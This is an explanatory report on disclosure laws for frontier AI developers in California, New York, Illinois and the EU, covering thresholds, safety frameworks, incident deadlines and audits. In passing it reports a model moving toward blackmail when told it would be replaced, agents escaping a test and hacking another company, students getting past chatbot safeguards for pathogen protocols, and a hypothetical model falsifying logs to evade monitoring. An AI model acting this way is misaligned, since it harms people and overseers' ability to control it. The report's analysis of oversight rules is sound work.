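# Transparency Requirements for Advanced AI Developers in National and International Law

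## What disclosure rules ask of AI developers, and how the demand arose

Transparency requirements for advanced AI developers are rules that require the companies building the most capable AI models to disclose how they assess and control serious risks. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, the European Union has similar duties in its AI Act, and some other governments rely on agreements that companies join voluntarily. Most of these rules apply to only a few developers. Most also concern rare and very large harms, such as a deliberate epidemic or an attack on a power grid, and leave deepfakes, privacy and biased decisions largely to other laws.

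### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. California's SB 53 defines frontier models as a subset of "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, produce general output and can be adapted to many distinct tasks (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). Even a very strong chess engine doesn't qualify, because it performs only one task. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gave OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of frontier models. Newer models have since overtaken all four, so legislators need a definition that still works as the leading models change, rather than a list of names.

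Legislators have mostly defined frontier AI by training compute rather than performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, defines it by performance, as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of capability benchmarks. That is close to what people mean by the term, but a developer can learn its model's score only after building the model, which is late if precautions are meant to be ready beforehand.

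Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One Nvidia A100 processor running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations (Heim and Koessler 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that rate, about ten thousand of these processors would need a year to reach 10^26, the threshold in the US state laws. The EU's threshold is 10^25, a tenth as much. Both thresholds count total operations, although the Assembly committee's analysis wrongly defines FLOP as operations "per second".

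Heim and Koessler's case for counting training operations starts from scaling laws, the observed regularity that models make fewer prediction errors as training compute grows. Fewer errors tend to go with greater capabilities, and a more capable model is both more useful to someone with bad intentions and more likely to have many people relying on it when it fails. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and that the company renting out the computers can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms, and a developer that trains less to stay under it will usually end up with a weaker model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly says that laws use the measure because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

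Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They want regulators to use it as a first filter and then choose safeguards based on tests of the model itself. That advice suits disclosure rules fairly well, because if the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has only written some unnecessary documents. A filter this crude is much harder to defend when models above the threshold are banned.

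Training compute is also becoming a worse proxy for capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Developers also now get more of their improvement from sources other than the initial large training run. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only that run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total. California's legislators also counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), which now looks like the better choice because *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that reinforcement learning has grown in relative importance. The same work notes the growth of "test-time compute", the computing power a model uses while answering. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the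 existing regimes, finds that none attaches any duty to test-time compute.

### The harms in view

The US state laws address what they call catastrophic risk. California's law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model evading the control of its developer or user. It can also result from the model carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, because legislators wanted to cover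 only the danger that the model adds.

In 2025 the Assembly committee collected the available evidence that such things could happen. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students using chatbots took less than an hour to get past the safeguards and obtain a list of four candidate pandemic pathogens, with protocols for making them. In 2022 researchers reversed the settings of an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. These results are alarming, but nobody made a pathogen or a nerve agent. The drug-design system was also a specialised tool, which a law about general-purpose models would not cover.

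On loss of control, the committee relied on laboratory findings. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers told a model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model moved towards blackmail. The committee acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about what such experiments imply. That disagreement has since changed because OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test in the summer of 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

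### Who learns what

Much of what developers must disclose under transparency rules never reaches the public, so it helps to ask who can read each document.

The public gets two documents, a safety framework and a transparency report. The safety framework is a standing description of how a developer identifies, tests for and limits catastrophic risks, including the capability level at which it would add safeguards. The transparency report, which companies often call a system card or model card, is published with a particular new model and covers its intended uses and limits. The largest developers' reports also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. Readers can compare what the company said it would do with what it reports having done. In California, the company may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security,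 but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

Developers also submit some reports to government offices in confidence. An incident report describes what went wrong, when, and why the event meets the legal definition of a critical safety incident. An internal-use report covers models that the company uses internally, which may be months from release or have no planned release. California's developers send both to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally submitting the internal-use summaries every three months. Both are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public instead gets a yearly summary of incidents with the names removed.

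Authorities also receive information through whistleblower channels. Employees can report that a developer's activities pose a serious danger or that it has broken the disclosure rules, and the law forbids the developer to retaliate. California also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel inside the company.

Business customers are a less obvious audience for disclosure. A firm that builds a medical or banking product on someone else's model inherits that model's weaknesses, and it can guard against them only if it knows what the developer tested for and what the tests found. The expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened on frontier models said in its June 2025 report, which the Assembly committee quotes, that other companies in the supply chain can use information about risks and mitigations to adjust their own safety practices. These companies may get the information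 from public documents or from technical papers that the developer gives them directly.

Finally, in an independent audit, an outside body examines whether a developer does what its safety framework or the law requires. The auditor may see unredacted records that are closed to other outsiders, who read the auditor's conclusions instead. Developers write the frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and internal-use reports themselves, so only audits and whistleblowers offer a routine way to check a developer's account against someone else's.

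### From voluntary commitments to a vetoed bill

The first organised demand for disclosure in the United States had no legal force. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted at the time that one theme of the announcement was greater openness towards the public and among the companies. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* gives the full text of the eight commitments, which include testing by internal and external "red teams" (people who try to make a model misbehave), protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies. Today's transparency reports grew out of the sixth commitment, in which the companies promised to publish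 the safety evaluations they had run, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing for every significant new public release.

Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, pointed out in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* that the announcement included no way to enforce them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) repeated the reporting promise two months later.

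President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, made part of this compulsory. The order (Federal Register, 2023) invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a powerful "dual-use" model. The company had to describe its training plans and how it secured them, say who held the model's weights, and hand over the results of red-team tests. Until federal guidance on such testing existed, these had to include the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

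The order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure that the state laws later used, and at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. All of these reports went to the federal government, and the reporting section did not require any of them to be published.

A president can revoke an executive order at any time. Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The document lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda and gives no reason specific to AI.

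California had by then already tried to go much further. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Under the final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers would have had to publish a redacted safety protocol, report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, and send the same office a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive. From 2026 they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the findings.

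But the bill would mainly have regulated conduct. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely. It would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or from crimes by a model with little human supervision, or comparably grave harm. It could not have released the model, or used it for much beyond training and testing, if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations.

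Amendments had already weakened the bill. Earlier versions required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury to a dedicated state division, and the amendments removed both the perjury clause and the division, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The bill still had opponents, including eight of California's members of Congress, who wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", Mission Local reports.

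Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted any such law to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He still saw a problem to solve, and did not think it belonged to the federal government alone. A California-only approach "may well be warranted", he wrote, and the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

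The objection about basic functions is half right. The shutdown capability, the protocol and the audit would have applied to every covered model whatever its use, but the ban on release depended on the risk. The objection about size is harder to reconcile with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. That law kept the threshold at 10^26 operations and reserved its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, though revenue is no better a measure of danger. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new law dropped the shutdown requirement, the duties before training, the annual audits, the 72-hour deadline and the penalties tied to computing costs. This suggests that the size test was not the real obstacle to Newsom's signature.

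The field is now divided among three positions. Supporters of laws like SB 53 argue that compulsory disclosure is the right place to start. Others, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI in an interview with Mission Local, argue that disclosure is too weak without binding standards and mandatory audits. The Trump administration and its allies want state disclosure laws to give way to either voluntary cooperation or one national rule. The June 2026 order described in NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) takes the voluntary approach, while the order in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) aims for a national rule.

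## The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Much of what SB 53 requires was already common practice among the largest developers when Newsom signed it in September 2025. In the findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), legislators acknowledged that the major companies had been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but thought that some developers reported too little and too inconsistently. The law has made publishing these frameworks compulsory since January 2026. New York and Illinois later reused most of California's wording, often sentence for sentence.

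### Whom SB 53 covers

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who has started training one and intends to use that much, so the duties can begin before the model is finished. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's model probably falls outside the law, because the definition depends on the computing power the developer itself has used or plans to use.

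A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory inside a rich company therefore counts as large.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a basic transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect the whistleblower rules. Only large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and report on internal use, and only they can be fined under the law. A developer with $400 million in revenue must therefore report a critical safety incident, but faces no fine under SB 53 if it does not.

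### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten topics. It must set out the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company then applies, and how the company reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe the company's internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and the use of outside assessors and of national, international and industry standards. Finally, it must give the criteria for updating the framework and address the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

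SB 53 specifies the topics a company must address but lets the company decide how to address them. It doesn't require any particular test or set a level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back.

The framework has legal force because the company must comply with it. If a company writes that outside experts will test every model before release, and then releases one without that testing, it breaks the law, even though the law itself doesn't require outside testing. A competitor that promised only to "consider" outside testing would not break the law by skipping it. The risk is that companies will respond by promising less.

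A company can also change the promises in its framework, which it must review at least once a year. It must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. The statute doesn't require advance notice, so the public may learn of a weaker safeguard up to 30 days after the company adopts it.

### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. This is undemanding for developers below the revenue threshold, because an ordinary product page would contain most of what they must report. Their report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

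Large frontier developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to follow their framework. They can include all of this in a system card.

A substantially modified version of an existing model also needs a report. But a large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it has some control over how often it must produce one.

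Release here means letting outsiders use the model, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Giving it to an outside firm mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. Even a highly capable model therefore needs no transparency report if a company uses it only internally.

Developers don't need any office's approval to make redactions for trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must keep the full version for five years. A state investigator who doubts the published explanation can therefore ask for the full version.

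No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The wording does not limit the ban to required documents or other formal reports, so it presumably covers blog posts and interviews. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

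### Internal use and critical safety incidents

The confidential summaries on internal use cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk that a large frontier developer has made, so a developer that examines its internal models lightly will have little to summarise. The developer may also replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one.

Incident reporting depends on a definition with four parts. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

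- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

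The four tests are hard to meet. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's most capable model, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident, because nobody would yet have been hurt. Only the deception test covers near misses, and it excludes a model that causes trouble without deceiving its developer. An intrusion such as the one OpenAI's agents made into Hugging Face in 2026 is reportable only if it meets one of the four tests, however serious it looks.

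The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The report is short, but the developer must also state in it whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can file reports too, but the office is required to review only those from developers.

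### Whistleblowers and fines in California

SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a danger or breach to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to fix it, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe it is real. An engineer in another department who discovers the same facts has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

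The protection is fairly strong for those who have it. An employee who sues must first show that whistleblowing probably contributed to the employer's action. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. Large developers must also give anyone who uses the anonymous internal channel a monthly update on the investigation. Every quarter, they must share the complaints with their officers and directors, except that a complaint is not shared with anyone accused in it.

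Only the Attorney General can seek fines under the disclosure rules. A company can be fined for a missing or defective document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow its own framework. The fine depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold.

### What New York changes

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). After negotiating with the legislature, she signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed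 the original article and replaced it with one based on California's text. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California and New York list the same topics for a company's framework, but New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one, while California asks only how the company "approaches" it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical despite this difference in wording. An Attorney General could use the difference against a vague document, though no court has yet said how much detail is enough.

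New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger prevents a company from delaying its report by prolonging its investigation. New York kept California's definition of an incident, so its office will learn sooner about the same narrow set of events. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

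Large frontier developers must also register. From 1 January, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and owners. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only holders of 50% or more, so many will have no one to name. Companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

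These filings go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Large developers fund the office through a fee that divides the cost of administering the law among them. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that its statement is missing or false.

The power of New York's office to make rules may be the most important difference from California's law. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a narrow power to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. New York's office can write regulations to carry out the whole act, and it may consider new reporting or publication requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident or copies of companies' frameworks. Developers also need the New York office's agreement to submit internal-use summaries on any schedule other than quarterly, whereas in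 California they only have to announce the schedule they have chosen.

The limits of this power are less clear. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that the governor thinks the state could also require safeguards like an AI "kill switch". The rulemaking section covers reporting and publication, so requiring such a safeguard would probably take a new statute.

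The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, again only from large frontier developers. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on other laws for protection.

New York is still hiring people to administer and enforce its law. The office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, as Spangler reported, a little over three months before the law's start date. It opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit that was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will cover data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety as well as frontier models, according to James's *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (2026).

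### What Illinois adds

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026 by votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment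 depend on the audit's result.

The company must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, recommends improvements and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first published audit could appear well after January 2028.

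Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act's audit requirement as a step from self-reporting to independent verification. It is a real step, but the audit's scope is limited. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. Because the company must follow its own framework, the auditor must examine what the company actually did. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate or check incident reporting, which falls under a different section.

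Most of the act takes effect earlier, on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only the framework and audit duties start in 2028. So throughout 2027 a large developer's transparency report in Illinois must summarise assessments made under a safety framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. In practice the company will already have one because California requires it.

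Illinois took its whistleblower section largely from California and its 72-hour deadline, registration, fee and fines from New York, but companies must renew their registration every year and send incident reports to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The Illinois law also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can check and compare them more easily.

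### The three laws side by side

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Office that receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Safety framework* | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 |
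| Transparency report at release | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Internal-use summaries* | Quarterly, or on a schedule the developer specifies | Quarterly, or on a schedule the office accepts | Quarterly, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
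| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration and ownership statement* | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Fee to cover the state's costs* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit* | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine* | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
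| First yearly public report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

*Large frontier developers only.

In its analysis of the Illinois law, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, since developers will offer their models in all of them. This is convincing for the published documents, because a company can write one framework and one transparency report that satisfy all three laws. The confidential filings are more fragmented, and each office sees only what companies send it or another government passes on. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

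The laws also let federal rules replace some of these requirements. In California and New York, the state office can designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's. New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would let a developer satisfy the entire act this way, but only if the federal rule also required equivalent independent audits.

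### A worked example

Suppose a privately held company had $2 billion in revenue in 2026. On 16 February 2027, it releases a new model, trained with more than 10^26 operations, to customers throughout the United States. It would have the following obligations.

- By 1 January 2027, it files disclosure statements with New York's office and the Illinois agency, naming its owners of 5% or more. It also owes each state its share of the administrative costs. California has no such requirement. The company's safety framework must already be on its website, for California and, from this date, for New York.
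- By the time of release on 16 February, it publishes a transparency report with the basic facts about the model and the summaries of its risk assessments, in a machine-readable format for Illinois. One document can serve all three states. The company doesn't have to send it to any of them or wait for approval. If it redacts anything, it keeps the full version until February 2032.
- Every three months, unless it has arranged another schedule, it sends a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments to each of the three state offices. If it counts from 1 January, its first summaries for New York and Illinois are due around the end of March.
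- During 2027, it reviews its framework at least once. If it makes a material change, it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- Around the end of 2027, it renews its Illinois statement. From 1 January 2028 Illinois also requires the framework, and the company must hire its auditor for that year. The New York statement lasts until around the end of 2028, provided nothing material changes.

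Suppose that at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027 the company's engineers discover that the new model has been falsifying its activity logs to avoid monitoring. The model did this outside any test, and the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company must report to New York's office, the Illinois agency and the Illinois Attorney General by 9 a.m. on 4 March, and to California's Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. If the engineers also find an imminent risk to life, the company must alert the police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on 2 March.

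If the company had instead released the model with no transparency report, each state's Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. The maximum total of $3 million would be 0.15% of its annual revenue.

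## The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act covers many more companies than the three state laws, and most of what those companies disclose under it goes to a regulator rather than the public. The Act places duties on every "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly a company that develops such a model and offers it in the EU. It adds heavier duties for the few providers whose models pose "systemic risk". Both sets of duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until a year later.

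### The two tiers

As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is a thousandth of the one in the US state laws, so the lower tier includes many models that are not generally considered frontier models.

Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation on the model, give firms that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Only the training summary has to be public. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

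The Act defines systemic risk much more loosely than the state laws define catastrophic risk, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, can spread widely, and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mostly match the American list, but they also include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which have no counterpart in the state definitions.

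The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. The classification does not depend on revenue, so a small company with a very large model has the same basic duties as Google, although the EU's Code of Practice allows it to report in less detail.

Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing an upper-tier model (Article 52). Under Article 55 they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a bulletin from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but did not change these dates.

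### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires a provider to assess and reduce systemic risk but contains little guidance on how to do so. Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

The Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way for companies to show that they have met their legal duties. However, the Code's safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

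The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter centres on a standard form on which providers document their models. According to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories promise to keep the form up to date, pass on the relevant information, and protect the information's quality and security. This information is for the authorities and companies that build on the model, rather than the public. The copyright chapter offers practical ways to set up the copyright policy that Article 53 requires. Both chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is for those in the upper tier.

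### The safety framework and the decision to proceed

Signatories of the safety chapter must write a safety framework, as large developers must in California, but the Code specifies the framework's contents in more detail. For each of the main systemic risks, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. One tier might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and a higher tier might be the ability to help an expert design a new pathogen. At least one tier must be above what the current model has reached. The company describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. Unlike California's law, the Code also requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.

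The company may then continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities and its safeguards may fail. If the risks are too high, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. If necessary, it must also restrict the model or take it off the market.

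This is the Code's most important difference from the state laws, which let a company write a framework with no stopping point. The limit is weaker than it sounds, because the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. But it must justify those criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the company's final approval.

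The company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it. Each assessment must list any departures from the framework since the previous assessment and give the reasons for them.

The chapter also gives outsiders a larger role than California's law does. If no independent evaluator tested the model, the company must explain why an exception applied. After release, the company must normally give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning the model produces. The company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

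### The model report

A signatory must also send the AI Office a model report, the Code's counterpart to the transparency report. In it, the company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It must provide all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and explain how it ran and scored the tests. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test to help officials interpret the results for themselves.

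In the report, the company outlines the techniques it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models. It also tells the AI Office about changes that could affect the wider risk, such as a much more efficient architecture or written reasoning that people find harder to follow.

The company must give the AI Office the report by the day of release, without redactions except those that national security law requires. If the Office believes that the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The Office does not have to approve the model before release, so customers may be using it for three weeks before officials see the full evidence. The company must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

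### What the public can read

The Code requires companies to publish much less. It asks for summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Companies may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They do not need to publish a summary for a model that meets the Code's test for being at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

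California's law has no such condition, so a large developer can't avoid publishing there by arguing that publication wouldn't reduce risk. But no state office routinely receives anything as detailed as the model report. EU regulators therefore get more information than officials in California, New York or Illinois, although the Code guarantees the public less.

The difference for readers is smaller in practice, because anyone in Europe can read what the largest developers publish under California law. The EU also requires a public training summary, which the three state laws do not. Many companies have supplied only thin summaries or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

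### Deadlines for incident reports

The Code's deadline for a first report to the AI Office depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

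The deadline runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model contributed to the incident. A company gets twice as long to report a death as a hacked server, presumably because a blackout or an intrusion may still be spreading when the report arrives.

The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved and what the company is doing about it. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends updates at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution and must include a root cause analysis. The company must keep its records of the incident for at least five years.

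The European and American definitions of an incident each omit some events that the other covers. Under the Code, a company must report the theft of a model's weights within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. The company in the earlier example had to report its model's falsified logs in all three states, but none of the Code's four categories clearly covers false logs that have not yet harmed anyone.

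If that company were a signatory to the Code and had released its model in the EU on the same day, 16 February, it would have had to finalise its framework by 2 February and normally send the AI Office its model report by the day of release. After discovering the false logs, it would probably have to revise the report, because the discovery would undermine its case that the risks were acceptable. The deadline for that revision under the Code is only "a reasonable amount of time", while New York and Illinois would expect to be told of the discovery within 72 hours.

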